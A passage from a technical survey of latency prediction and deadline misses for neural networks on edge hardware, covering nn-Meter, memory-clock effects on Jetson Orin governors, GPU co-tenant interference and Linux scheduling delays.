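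Larger devices have more such routines, and a network can fail to use them in more ways. In *Collate*, Huai, Liu and colleagues (2022) found only a weak relationship between FLOPs and latency for variants of one network on five devices, including a laptop, two Jetson boards and a phone. They also found that AlexNet took from 13.6 to 236 ms depending on the device, even though its operation count is the same on all of them.

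### The work that MACs leave out

In *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, Lee, Choi and Park (2026) examined why the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) fails to predict inference time. They ran ten well-known image classifiers on a small computer with a quad-core processor and found no correlation between MACs and inference time.

The MAC count can be a very poor guide to latency. In a test of three tiny digit-reading networks, latency rose as the count fell. The first network used ordinary convolutions, needed 1.19 million MACs and took 3.3 ms. The second replaced each convolution with two smaller ones, which cut the count to 0.62 million but raised the time to 4.0 ms. The third used depthwise separable convolutions, the main technique behind MobileNets and other networks designed for phones, which filter each channel on its own and then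 mix the channels. It needed only 0.13 million MACs, about a tenth of the first network's count, but took 6.0 ms.

Lee and colleagues then broke down the time that four of the larger networks spent in their convolution layers (in ms):

| Operation | ResNet50 | InceptionV4 | Xception | ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution itself | 201 | 766 | 1,269 | 191 |
| Slice and narrow | 0 | 2 | 992 | 137 |
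| Empty and view | 4 | 12 | 230 | 21 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Total | 207 | 782 | 2,510 | 350 |

The operations `slice` and `narrow` select part of an array, `empty` reserves memory, and `view` changes an array's shape without copying it. None of them multiplies anything, so a count of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) leaves them out. They take almost no time in ResNet50 and InceptionV4 but about half the total time in Xception, which relies on depthwise separable convolutions.

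These operations explain only part of the failure. Xception's convolutions alone take 1,269 ms, compared with 766 ms for InceptionV4's, although Xception has fewer MACs. On a 24-core desktop processor, Xception is faster, at about 14 ms compared with 36 ms for InceptionV4. Xception may be slower on the small device because PyTorch processes depthwise convolutions there one channel at a time, extracting each channel and allocating memory for its result. Another library might avoid much of that work, so these times depend on the library as well as the network and processor.

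### Adding up measured layers

A lookup table accounts for the hardware. The engineer times each type and size of layer once on the device, stores the results, and adds up the entries for a new network's layers. This only works for layers in the table. Zhang, Han and colleagues put the number of possible settings for a convolution at about 0.7 billion, so a search that freely varies the number of channels soon needs entries that nobody has measured.

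The sum can also be wrong even when every layer is in the table, because the device doesn't run the layers exactly as designed. A compiler or similar software first turns the network into kernels, the pieces of code that the chip executes one after another, and it often fuses neighbouring layers into a single kernel. For example, when a convolution and the activation that follows it (a simple function applied to each number) run as two kernels, the convolution writes its whole output to memory and the activation reads it back. A fused kernel applies the activation to each number as soon as it is ready, which avoids that writing and reading. Adding up the times of separately measured layers still includes the time spent on both.

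Zhang, Han and colleagues measured the effect on MobileNetV2, using a phone's ordinary processor (CPU), a phone's GPU and an Intel accelerator called a VPU:

| Device | Measured (ms) | Sum of layers (ms) | Sum of fused kernels (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone CPU | 45.57 | 51.23 (12% too high) | 45.41 |
| Phone GPU | 10.18 | 12.31 (21% too high) | 9.91 |
| Intel VPU | 22.64 | 33.86 (50% too high) | 23.18 |

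Adding component times can give the wrong total latency even without fusion. *Taming Asynchronous CPU-GPU Coupling for Frequency-aware Latency Estimation on Mobile Edge* (2026) points out that the CPU often prepares one kernel while the GPU is still computing another, so adding the CPU and GPU times counts the overlap twice.

### Regressions on measured kernels

To add up kernels instead of layers, an engineer has to know which layers the compiler fuses. The rules differ between devices, and *lm-Meter* (2025) notes that users usually can't see them. nn-Meter, the predictor that Zhang, Han and colleagues built, works them out with a stopwatch. It times two operations separately and then together, and concludes that the device fuses them if

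T₁ + T₂ − T₁₂ > 0.5 × min(T₁, T₂)

On the phone GPU, a pooling operation took 5.08 microseconds and an activation took 3.50, but the two together took only 6.00. That saves 2.58 microseconds, more than half the activation's time, so the GPU fuses the two operations. On the phone CPU, they took 24.48 microseconds together and a total of 24.41 separately, so the CPU does not fuse them.

nn-Meter then needs a latency for each kernel at any size. It uses random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, with inputs such as image size, filter size and number of channels. A straight line wouldn't do, because latency on the GPU and VPU rises in steps: adding channels costs nothing for a while and then a lot at once. Random measurements miss many of these steps, so nn-Meter takes extra ones wherever its predictions are poor. With the same number of measurements, this raised the share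 of convolutions on the phone CPU that it predicted to within 10% from 22% to 72%.

nn-Meter estimates a network's latency by adding up the estimated latencies of its kernels. On a test set of 26,000 networks, its estimates were within 10% of the measured latency for 99.0% of networks on the CPU, 99.1% on the GPU and 83.4% on the VPU. Collecting the measurements took 1 to 4.5 days per device. The same general approach works on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. In *A Study on Inference Latency for Vision Transformers on Mobile Devices* (2025), the better regressions had average errors of at most 4.8% on phone CPUs and 8.6% on phone GPUs.

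Regressions typically fail when the device switches to different code and their inputs don't reflect the change. In one example from *Accelerating Mobile Inference through Fine-Grained CPU-GPU Co-Execution* (2025), the predicted time for part of a layer was 481 microseconds and the measured time was 379. The prediction became 375 once the inputs included which kernel the software would choose and how it would divide the work. On the VPU, nn-Meter reports a large convolution that took 629 ms alone but 189 ms inside a network, where the chip merged it with the following pooling layer. The fusion tests had not detected this merge because it happens only with very large convolutions.

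### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network can learn effects such as fusion without explicit rules. Its input is a graph of the whole network whose latency it predicts, with operations and their sizes as nodes and the flow of data as edges. It repeatedly updates each node's description using those of its neighbours, then combines all the descriptions into one latency estimate. It learns from measured latencies of complete networks, which already include fusion.

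This approach is weak on unfamiliar designs. Zhang, Han and colleagues trained an early graph predictor, BRP-NAS, on four families of networks and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each family. On average, its predictions were within 10% of the measured latency for only 8.5% of networks, compared with 22.1% for predictions based on operation counts and 89.2% for nn-Meter. The comparison put BRP-NAS at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it was built for small variations on one design.

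Graph predictors have improved a lot since then. *NN-Former* (2025) compares predictors trained only on other model families by their average error on AlexNet variants. The error was 44.7% for FLOPs, 31.7% for BRP-NAS, 11.5% for NN-Former itself and 7.2% for nn-Meter. On that family, nn-Meter was still the most accurate, but *Node-wise Feature Encoding for Neural Performance Prediction* (2026) reports that graph predictors now beat it across ten families. They may also need fewer measurements. According to *HiFi-LLP* (2026), BRP-NAS needed 900 and some newer predictors need 200 or fewer, while nn-Meter timed about 14,000 convolutions for one phone GPU.

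### Moving a predictor to another phone

A latency predictor built for one phone may not work on another, even when their GPUs are from the same series. Zhang, Han and colleagues used their predictor for the Adreno 640 to estimate latency on the lower-end Adreno 630. It was within 10% for every MobileNetV1 variant, but for only 2.3% of AlexNets and none of the VGG networks. No single correction factor would have fixed the predictions, because ordinary convolutions run faster on the 640 while depthwise ones take about the same time on both. A predictor rebuilt from new measurements was within 10% for 99.0% of networks. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) still lists prediction for new hardware as an unsolved problem.

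In *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, Tu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tried a less demanding fix called calibration, which adjusts a trained predictor with a few measurements from the new device. They studied small language models that take seconds to answer. They trained a predictor on 204 requests from a Pixel 8 Pro and used it on a Pixel 8, where its R² for total latency was −0.974.

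A negative R² means that the total squared error is larger than if the predictor had always given the mean of the measured times. Here it was 1.974 times as large. Calibrating the predictor with six requests from the Pixel 8 raised R² to 0.940 on the other 50 and cut the average error from 73% to 18%.

An 18% error is still far too large for choosing a model whose latency is close to the deadline. R² is high because the requests varied so much. The published errors imply that the measured times had a standard deviation of about 4.9 seconds, and the root-mean-square error after calibration was 1.2 seconds, which is small only relative to that spread.

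Going from the Pixel 8 to the Pixel 8 Pro worked less well. Twenty calibration requests raised R² from −28.2 to only 0.408, with an average error of 32%. Tu and colleagues attribute this to having only 56 training requests. But latencies on the Pro also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds, which lowers R² for the same error. The typical error was 1.1 seconds, slightly smaller than in the other direction.

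The two phones have the same main chip, Google's Tensor G3, so it's surprising that the uncalibrated predictions were so poor. Tu and colleagues didn't require the same prompts on both phones, and the differences may come partly from prompts or software rather than hardware.

### Too fast or too slow

A latency prediction that is 5% too low adds as much to the average error as one that is 5% too high, but it does more harm when it leads to a missed deadline. Suppose the deadline is 10 ms and a network that typically takes 10.3 ms is predicted to take 9.8 ms. The developer deploys it, and most of its outputs are late. If the prediction is wrongly above 10 ms, the developer rejects a network that would have been fast enough and uses a slightly less accurate one that still meets the deadline.

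The remedy is to aim below the deadline, and the size of the predictor's errors determines how far. Suppose the true latency is normally distributed around the prediction p, with a standard deviation of 4% of p. The chance that the network is too slow is

P(too slow) = 1 − Φ((10 − p) / 0.04p)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a prediction of 9.8 ms, the standard deviation is 0.392 ms and the deadline is 0.51 standard deviations away, so the chance is about 30%. For a prediction of 9.2 ms, the deadline is 2.17 standard deviations away and the chance is about 1.5%. Getting it down to 0.1% would take a prediction of 8.9 ms. If the errors were twice as large, the network predicted at 9.2 ms would have a 14% chance of being too slow.

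A search over many networks makes this worse. If 1,000 candidates all actually take 10.5 ms, a predictor with 4% errors will put about 120 of them under a 10 ms deadline. Slower networks also tend to be more accurate, so a search that picks the most accurate network predicted to meet the deadline may well pick one of those 120.

*GCoDE* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a check for latency predictions that are too low. It designs networks that run partly on a small device and partly on a nearby server, and estimates their latency with a graph predictor. Depending on the hardware, 72% to 85% of the predictions are within 10%. GCoDE also keeps a table of measured times for each operation, including communication. It treats their sum as a lower bound, since the real run has extra overheads, and uses the sum whenever the predictor gives a lower latency.

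The sum of the layer latencies is a lower bound only if the operations run one after another and none are fused. For MobileNetV2 on the phone GPU, the sum was 12.31 ms but the real latency was 10.18 ms. The check would have replaced a correct prediction with one 21% too high, and a developer with an 11 ms deadline would have rejected a network that meets it. That mistake is less harmful than accepting a network that misses its deadline. The check also misses some predictions that are too low. If the latencies in the table add up to 8 ms, the predictor gives 9.5 ms and the network takes 10.5 ms, the check leaves the prediction unchanged.

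A predictor can also estimate its own uncertainty, as HiFi-LLP does, so that the developer can allow more time when a prediction is less certain. *GraphPerf-RT* (Pivezhandi, Banisharif et al., 2025) does something similar for ordinary parallel programs on embedded boards. Its 95% ranges contained 99.9% of the measured values, so they were wider than necessary. Using such wide ranges to meet a deadline again sacrifices performance but does not cause missed deadlines.

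Timing the chosen network on the real device shows whether the predictor underestimated its latency. If the predictor overestimates a network's latency and the search rejects it for that reason, the error goes unnoticed because nobody times rejected networks.

### The slowest runs

The 1.5% in the example is the chance that the network's typical latency is over 10 ms, not its miss rate, so a network that passes this test can still have late runs. nn-Meter is trained on averages of 50 runs, with the phone's CPU fixed at its highest speed. Fifty runs have only a 39% chance of including any of the slowest 1%. nn-Meter also can't distinguish two networks with the same average latency, even if one is as erratic as LaneNet.

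Training on p99 latencies instead of averages would take many more runs per kernel, and adding up the kernels' p99s could overestimate the network's p99. Suppose a network has 100 kernels that each take 0.1 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 ms. Each kernel's p99 is then about 0.123 ms, and the sum is 12.3 ms. If the kernels vary independently, slow ones and fast ones mostly cancel out, and the network's p99 is only 10.2 ms. If they all slow down together, it is 12.3 ms. Timing the kernels separately doesn't show which case applies.

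Some newer predictors include the chip's clock speeds among their inputs, but other programs running at the same time also affect latency. The 13% slowdown that another program caused in Kang's test would raise a network's latency from 9.2 ms to 10.4 ms. The network would then miss its 10 ms deadline in most cycles, even though the prediction was exactly right for the network running alone.

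## Jetson Orin boards: how an ignored memory clock causes missed deadlines

nn-Meter's predictions assume that the phone's CPU runs at its highest speed. Robots and drones seldom run that way for long, because high clock speeds drain the battery and heat the case. Software called a governor lowers the clocks when it can. If a network has a deadline, the governor needs to know how far it can lower them before outputs come late. On NVIDIA's Jetson Orin boards, that prediction can fail because of a clock that the usual latency models leave out.

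### How a governor chooses a clock speed

A processor's power is roughly proportional to f·V², where f is the clock frequency and V the supply voltage. A higher clock frequency needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly as f³. Halving the frequency cuts power to about an eighth. The computation then takes twice as long, so it uses about a quarter of the energy. Real savings are smaller because parts of the board draw power regardless of the clock frequency.

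The governors that come with the boards respond to how busy the processors are and take no account of deadlines. A governor that does needs a latency model, and the usual one is

T(f) = k/f + b

where k is the work that speeds up with the clock and b is the time that doesn't depend on it. The governor picks the lowest available clock at which r·T(f) ≤ D. Here D is the deadline and r is a safety factor slightly above 1 that allows for jitter. Solving for f gives

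f ≥ k / (D/r − b).

FLAME, the estimator in *Taming Asynchronous CPU-GPU Coupling for Frequency-aware Latency Estimation on Mobile Edge*, extends this model to two clocks. For each layer, it fits separate k and b values for the CPU and GPU, plus a term for the overlap or waiting between them. The GPU has to wait for instructions when the CPU clock is low, but above a certain CPU clock, the CPU issues them before the GPU needs them and the overlap stays roughly constant. FLAME then combines the layer times into a timeline of the whole network.

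A Jetson AGX Orin has 29 CPU clock speeds and 11 GPU clock speeds, which make 319 combinations. Timing ResNet50 at all of them took 43 minutes. Timing the language model Qwen2-7B took 304 hours, because its latency also depends on the length of the text. FLAME times only one combination in 16 and a few text lengths, which cut the measurement time to two minutes for ResNet50 and four minutes for Qwen2-7B. Its latency estimates had an average error of 8.14%.

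FLAME's governor first holds the CPU clock at its maximum and finds the lowest GPU clock that meets the deadline. It then keeps that GPU clock and lowers the CPU clock as far as the deadline allows. This takes at most 40 predictions instead of 319. In tests, the governor delivered about 23% more performance per watt than zTT, a governor that learns by trial and error.

Those tests scored deadlines by dividing the achieved rate by the required rate, with a cap of 100%. This score is a poor measure of the miss rate. A network that needs 50 frames a second could alternate between 10 ms and 25 ms per frame and still score 100%, even though every second frame would miss its 20 ms deadline.

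### The clock that the model leaves out

The CPU and GPU on an Orin board share one memory, which has its own clock. FLAME counts memory transfers as part of b and treats b as constant. Kang showed that b changes with the memory clock.

Kang used two boards, an Orin Nano and a faster Orin NX. Both allow four fixed memory clocks: 204, 665.6, 2,133 and 3,199 MHz. The 15-watt power mode sets the memory to 2,133 MHz and the 25-watt mode sets it to 3,199 MHz. The mode without a power cap also ran at 2,133 MHz, so removing the 25-watt cap can slow the memory. The memory clock never changed under load in these tests. If a developer profiles a network in the 25-watt mode and deploys it in the 15-watt mode, the model's inputs don't reflect the change.

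With the processor clocks fixed, lowering the memory clock from 3,199 to 2,133 MHz raised the median latency of MobileNetV2 by 12% on the Nano and 16% on the NX. For a small language model, latency rose by 15% and 19%. A test program that does little except read weights from memory slowed by about 45% on both boards. TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for optimising networks, reduces data movement by fusing layers. Using it roughly halved the slowdown on the Nano.

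*Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) gives another example of how much memory can matter on an Orin Nano. One part of an image segmentation network ran 1.74 times faster on that board than a rival design, although it needed 2.57 times as many operations. On a workstation GPU with 6.6 times the memory bandwidth, it was slower than the rival.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, but they are close to those of MobileNetV2 on the Orin NX. A network has a deadline of 4.6 ms. The engineer profiles it with fast memory, finds k = 3.6 ms·GHz and b = 1.2 ms, and uses a safety factor of 1.035. The predicted time can then be at most 4.6/1.035 = 4.444 ms, and the rule picks

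f = 3.6 / (4.444 − 1.2) = 1.11 GHz.

The robot runs in a power mode with slower memory, which raises b to 1.35 ms. At 1.11 GHz, the network actually takes 3.6/1.11 + 1.35 = 4.59 ms. That is still under 4.6 ms, but a run only 0.2% slower than usual is late. The 0.15 ms error in b has used up almost the whole safety margin.

With the correct b, the lowest safe clock is 3.6/(4.444 − 1.35) = 1.163 GHz. Boards offer only certain clock speeds, and the next one up on the Orin NX is 1.173 GHz. At that speed the network takes 4.42 ms, which leaves 0.18 ms of slack.

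A safety factor of 1.035 covers an error of 3.5%, so FLAME's average error of 8% would be too large for a deadline this tight, even if the memory clock never changed. A governor that relies on FLAME needs a larger factor or has to correct FLAME's predictions while running.

### What happened on the boards

Kang profiled MobileNetV2 with the memory at 3,199 MHz, then used the rule to choose a GPU clock for a board with its memory at 2,133 MHz. For comparison, Kang refitted k and b at 2,133 MHz and applied the same rule again.

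| Board and deadline | Clock from old profile (MHz) | Misses | Clock after refit (MHz) | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX, 4.6 ms | 1,122 | 28.4% | 1,173 | 0.81% |
| Orin NX, 4.8 ms | 1,020 | 27.5% | 1,173 | 0.16% |
| Orin NX, 5.0 ms | 918 | 24.8% | 1,122 | 0.08% |
| Orin Nano, 9 ms | 408 | 100% | 510 | 0.1% |

Each figure is an average over runs of 1,000 cycles. Each result in the table comes from three runs, except the refitted results on the NX, which come from 13. Miss rates with the old profile varied by several percentage points between runs, but the gap between the two profiles is far larger.

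The refit needs only two timings, because the model has two unknowns. Suppose the network in the worked example takes 13.11 ms at 0.306 GHz and 4.88 ms at 1.02 GHz. Then

k = (13.11 − 4.88) / (1/0.306 − 1/1.02) = 3.6 ms·GHz

and b = 4.88 − 3.6/1.02 = 1.35 ms.

Miss rates jump from almost none to 100% because latency varies little at fixed clocks. In longer tests of 100,000 cycles, the 99.99th-percentile latency was at most 10% above the median. A fair share of cycles are late when an error in b puts the median just below the deadline, and nearly all are late when it puts the median slightly above.

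With the old profile, the other models missed deadlines more often than MobileNetV2 did on the NX. ResNet-50 missed 96% of its 14 ms deadlines, and the object detector YOLOv8s missed 86% of its 30 ms deadlines. Two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 missed every deadline in some settings. After the refit, all of these models missed less than 1% of their deadlines in these tests.

For the image networks, the higher clock used about 1 to 3% more energy per image. For the language models, it saved about 10 to 20 millijoules per token (a word or fragment of a word). A language model computes without pauses, so finishing sooner shortens how long the rest of the board draws power.

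### Profiling with slower memory, and other repairs

The opposite mistake, profiling with slow memory and deploying with fast memory, wastes energy because the model overestimates latency and the governor sets the clock higher than necessary. Kang tested all six ordered pairs of the three faster memory clocks. When the profile came from the faster memory, 24.8% to 100% of cycles were late. When it came from the slower memory, at most 0.1% were late, but the governor chose 1,173 MHz where 1,122 MHz would have been enough.

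An overestimate can also make a feasible deadline look impossible. In the worked example, the slow-memory profile predicts 4.42 ms at the top clock, or 4.57 ms with the safety factor. A governor using this profile would reject a 4.5 ms deadline, even though the network takes 4.27 ms with fast memory.

Adding a term m/f_mem to the model, where f_mem is the memory clock, made latency predictions worse for three of four workloads. Kang fitted the extended model at 665.6 and 3,199 MHz and tested it at 2,133 MHz. One matrix multiplication on the Nano ran 9% faster with the slower memory clock. At the faster clock, 42% of its kernels ran in a slow mode that took over 50% longer. Kang couldn't identify the cause of the slow mode, which did not occur on the NX or with TensorRT. Still, a governor that raises the memory clock to reduce latency could increase it.

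Kang therefore recommends a separate k and b for each memory clock. There are four memory clocks, so this at most quadruples the profiling. Two timings per memory clock were enough for three of the four workloads, but the fourth, which mostly reads memory, needed timings at every GPU clock.

A governor can also correct itself from measured latencies. After every ten predictions, FLAME compares them with the measured times and shifts later predictions by a smoothed average of the difference. Kang built a similar correction and started it from the old profile. With deadlines of 4.8 and 5.0 ms, it reached a workable clock within eight cycles and missed at most six deadlines before then. With a 4.6 ms deadline, it never settled, and switched between the top two clocks 13 to 15 times in 2,000 cycles.

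So the miss rates of 25 to 28% apply to a governor without feedback. Kang also tested the simpler GPU-only model, not FLAME. Both models ignore the memory clock, but nobody has measured how often FLAME's governor would miss these deadlines.

Feedback can't prevent a missed deadline in the current cycle because the clocks take time to change after a command: about 1 ms for the CPU, 5 ms for the GPU and 8 ms for memory. When Kang raised the memory clock after the first miss, the network recovered within three cycles and missed at most one more deadline.

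Two of FLAME's developers have since worked on a governor that also controls the memory clock. The governor, described in *DVFS for Small Language Model Inference on Mobile Edge Devices* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), sets the GPU and memory clocks together, by default once every 50 tokens. Inference used up to 12.4% less energy per token with it than with the built-in governors.

### Misses that come in a row

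The bursts of up to 16 misses described in the opening section come from a different experiment, in which Kang ran MobileNetV2 on the Nano while two CPU cores wrote to memory. In four such runs, a miss was 360 to 740 times more likely after another miss than if misses were independent. Figures on the NX were similar, and the image network ViT-Small had a burst of 20 misses.

The delay arises on the GPU. In the slowest cycles, computation took 0.39 ms longer than average, while the cycle started only about 0.03 ms later than usual. Temperature and memory load looked the same during bursts as at other times, but Kang logged them only every half second, and bursts are much shorter than that.

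It is less clear whether a co-tenant is needed for misses to cluster. In the main tests, the chance that one miss followed another was 0.54 even with no other program running. In a second set of 1.6 million cycles, it was 0.40 under heavy memory load and at most 0.07 without it. The two sets used different test programs and settings, which may explain the difference.

How much a network slows when the memory clock falls doesn't predict how many deadlines it will miss in a row. The memory-reading program slowed the most but never missed more than three in a row. MobileNetV2 slowed much less but had far longer runs of missed deadlines.

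### Longer answers and co-tenants

With the correct memory clock, the model is accurate for a short run of one network on an otherwise idle GPU. Two other conditions can still cause missed deadlines.

A language model slows down as its answer gets longer, because it reads stored data about all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Qwen2.5-1.5B slowed by 2.7% over 2,000 tokens at the NX's top clock. With a deadline of 27 ms per token, it missed 0.83% of deadlines in the first 500 tokens and 9.9% in the last 500. With a 28 ms deadline, a lower clock and an answer of 4,000 tokens, every one of the last 500 tokens was late. A test on only the first few hundred tokens would not have revealed either problem.

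The second condition is another model sharing the GPU. Kang ran ViT-Small ten times a second alongside MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2's median latency barely changed, and at the top clock it fell by about 7% because the extra work kept the GPU from going idle. But 10 to 14% of its runs had to wait for ViT-Small to finish, which delayed them by 4 to 7 ms. As a result, MobileNetV2 missed a 7 ms deadline in more than 2% of runs at every clock setting.

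ViT-Small takes 12.9 ms per run, so at ten runs a second it occupies the GPU 13% of the time. A MobileNetV2 run therefore has about a 13% chance of starting while the GPU is busy, which roughly matches the share of runs that were delayed.

The language model fared worse. Its median rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 ms per token, but 31% of tokens took 42 to 43 ms. The average was about 31 ms per token, or 32 tokens a second, so 31% is also the share we would expect if each of ViT-Small's ten runs per second delayed one token. With a 28 ms deadline, 32.3% of tokens were late. Profiling the medians again with the co-tenant running would not have revealed the problem, since they hardly changed.

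### Deciding whether to accept a deadline

Kang combined all these effects in one rule. The governor accepts a deadline D for an answer of H tokens at GPU clock f if

T(f) · (1 + γH) · r + M · f_test/f ≤ D.

T(f) is the model refitted at the current memory clock, r is the safety factor of 1.035, and γ is the drift, the fractional slowdown per token. M is the extra time to allow for a co-tenant. The governor finds M by running the network 200 times at clock f_test while the co-tenant is active. The ratio f_test/f increases M at lower clocks because the co-tenant's work also slows down. The governor picks the lowest clock that satisfies the rule and rejects the deadline if none does.

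For the language model running beside ViT-Small, T is 26.1 ms at the top clock, the slowdown over 2,000 tokens is about 2.5%, and M is 15.8 ms. The left side is

26.1 × 1.025 × 1.035 + 15.8 = 43.5 ms.

The rule rejects a deadline of 43 ms and accepts one of 44 ms. Over nine runs, only 0.11% of tokens missed the 44 ms deadline. The rule was too strict at 43 ms, since the top clock would have missed that deadline for only 0.41% of tokens.

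Kang tested the parts of the rule on MobileNetV2 with the same co-tenant and a 12 ms deadline. Without M, the rule chose 510 MHz and missed 20.4% of deadlines, whether or not the model had the right memory clock. With M based on the 98th percentile of the 200 test runs, it chose 816 MHz and missed 1.9%, although individual runs reached 2.7%. With M based on the longest test run, it chose 918 MHz and missed 0.22%, but it also rejected a 9 ms deadline that the network could have met.

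Those results all used one 200-run test. When Kang repeated the test before each of eight new trials, the longest run happened to be short in two of them. In those two, the governor chose 816 MHz and missed 3% of deadlines. Kang added an extra margin of 0.4 ms and ran ten more trials. All ten chose 918 MHz, with an average miss rate of 1.19%, but two still exceeded 2%. Eight trials at the next step up, 1,020 MHz, had no misses and used an estimated 1% more energy.

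The 2% miss budget is a target for service quality, not a hard guarantee. MobileNetV2 ran 33 times a second in these tests, so a 2% miss rate means a late output about every 1.5 seconds, or almost 2,400 an hour. The eight trials without a miss cover only 8,000 cycles, about four minutes of operation. If misses are independent, the true rate could still be up to about 45 an hour at 95% confidence. The rule also doesn't limit bursts of misses; that would require a weakly hard condition. It applies only while the co-tenant stays the same, so a new program on the GPU requires a new test.

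### Keeping programs apart on one GPU

Instead of allowing time for a co-tenant, an engineer can restrict what it may use. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, compared three NVIDIA methods:

- Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs use the GPU at the same time, but it doesn't isolate them from one another.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the processor cores and the memory in hardware. Only certain large GPUs have it, and the Orin boards do not.
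- Green Contexts restrict each program to some of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores that do the arithmetic. The programs still share the memory.

The researchers used an A100, which is a data-centre GPU, and two Jetson boards, the Orin Nano and the larger AGX Orin. For each of six image networks, they first searched for the highest rate at which three batches of 1,000 inferences produced no late result. Four of the networks reached these rates, in inferences per second:

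| Network | A100, whole | A100, MIG partition | Orin Nano, whole | Orin Nano, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 134 | 79 |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 127 | 70 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95 | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | 33 | 18 |

Giving a network half of the Orin Nano lowered its rate by 38 to 45%. MobileNetV2 could guarantee a result every 7.5 ms in that test with the whole GPU, but only every 12.7 ms with half of it. An engineer with a 10 ms deadline would have to choose between isolation and this network. (The Jetson boards ran versions optimised with TensorRT and the A100 did not, so the two machines aren't directly comparable.)

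Then one program ran at its highest rate while a second ran the same network at increasing rates. On the A100, MIG kept late results close to zero for medium-sized networks, though large networks produced a few when the second program ran at high rates. On the Orin Nano, Green Contexts did not isolate the programs as the researchers had expected. Running two networks together brought the board close to its 20-watt limit, and the GPU clock dropped to about half. Reserving a share of the cores helps little in that case, because halving the clock frequency f doubles k/f for both programs.

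Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the AGX Orin, which can draw 50 watts. They gave each program the same number of cores as before and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum. Isolation was nearly ideal. But the AGX Orin also has more memory bandwidth, and neither program was designed to overload the memory, so the result doesn't show how well Green Contexts would work beside a program like Kang's memory writer.

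Martín and colleagues study isolation because of functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions. ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on using AI in safety-related systems. According to Martín and colleagues, the technical report proposes running several different networks on the same input and combining their outputs by vote. This often requires two or three sets of hardware, but the researchers want to run the networks side by side on one GPU.

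Voting protects against a wrong answer from one network, but networks that share a GPU can all be late at the same time. On the Orin Nano, one drop in clock speed would slow all of them. Martín and colleagues judge MPS unsuitable for highly critical systems and conclude that none of the three methods makes timing fully predictable in every situation.

Programs that divide the GPU between them still share the CPU. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), execution time for ResNet50 roughly doubled once the number of programs exceeded half the number of CPU cores. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) reports that realistic sensor traffic, which competes for memory, can slow one type of robot control network from about 30 outputs a second to between 6 and 12.

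A neural network can also make other programs late. *Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured this on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose CPU and GPU share memory as they do on a Jetson. While the GPU ran a language model, robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. Limiting the model to 8 streaming multiprocessors instead of 48 barely reduced the slowdown. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the tasks did not slow down.

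Their scheduler, Ripple, limits the GPU's memory traffic instead. It turns the slack of each CPU task into an allowance:

allowance = (D − a) / κ

where a is a cautious estimate of the task's time without interference and κ is the delay that each gigabyte of GPU traffic adds. With invented values of D = 60 ms, a = 40 ms and κ = 2.5 ms per gigabyte, the GPU may move 8 gigabytes before the task finishes. One of the language models in the study moves 15.2 gigabytes for a single token, so Ripple has to pause it partway through, between layers. Pausing only between complete passes through the model was too slow: in one test, the worst-affected task missed 84.8% of its deadlines.

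Ripple kept every CPU task within a 2% miss budget in every combination tested. It updates a and κ after each job. Zhang and Ma twice started extra programs that read memory, and one task missed 0.6% of its deadlines the first time and 1.0% the second, compared with 60% and 67% without the updates.

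## A camera pipeline and a fusion reactor: delay added outside the network

The timings in *NetCut* covered only the computation on the GPU. In a control loop, the CPU usually has to start that computation for each new input and pass on the result, under an operating system that also runs other programs. An output can therefore be late even if the network always takes the same time to run.

NVIDIA has built a system that avoids this delay by bypassing the CPU. At DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego, most of the networks are so small that running them without a GPU is faster.

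### One frame through the CPU

Suppose a camera sends 60 frames a second to a computer that runs Linux. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, describe the usual path of a frame and the points where it can be held up:

1. The network card or camera interface interrupts the CPU to signal that a frame has arrived. Linux may put off part of the work of handling the interrupt.
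2. Linux wakes the program that is waiting for the frame. If another program is using the processor core, the woken program may have to wait its turn.
3. The program asks the GPU to run the network. The request goes through NVIDIA's driver, which guarantees no maximum time for it.
4. The program waits for the GPU to finish. If it sleeps in the meantime, Linux has to wake it again. If it keeps checking instead (busy-waiting), it reacts sooner but occupies a core.
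5. The program sends the result to a display or motor through another driver.

These delays are usually a matter of microseconds, and a test of a few thousand frames may never catch a long one.

### Real-time priority, core isolation and CUDA graphs

Engineers can reduce the delays in several ways without changing this path. The simplest is real-time priority. By default, Linux tries to give every program a fair share of the processor. Siewior explains in *Theory of operation* that a program that has just become ready may have to wait while the current one uses up its share. If the ready program has real-time priority, Linux switches to it at once and lets it run until it stops on its own or a more urgent one becomes ready. Even then, some parts of Linux can't be interrupted, but a real-time version, PREEMPT_RT, reduces these to a few short stretches of code.

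Core isolation reserves a processor core for one program and moves background work, such as timers and most interrupts, to other cores. The Linux kernel documentation's *CPU Isolation* advises against calling the operating system from an isolated core, because any call can bring back the disturbances. This advice is hard to follow in a program that has to send work to a GPU driver every cycle. Isolation also leaves fewer cores for other programs, and a Jetson Orin Nano has only six.

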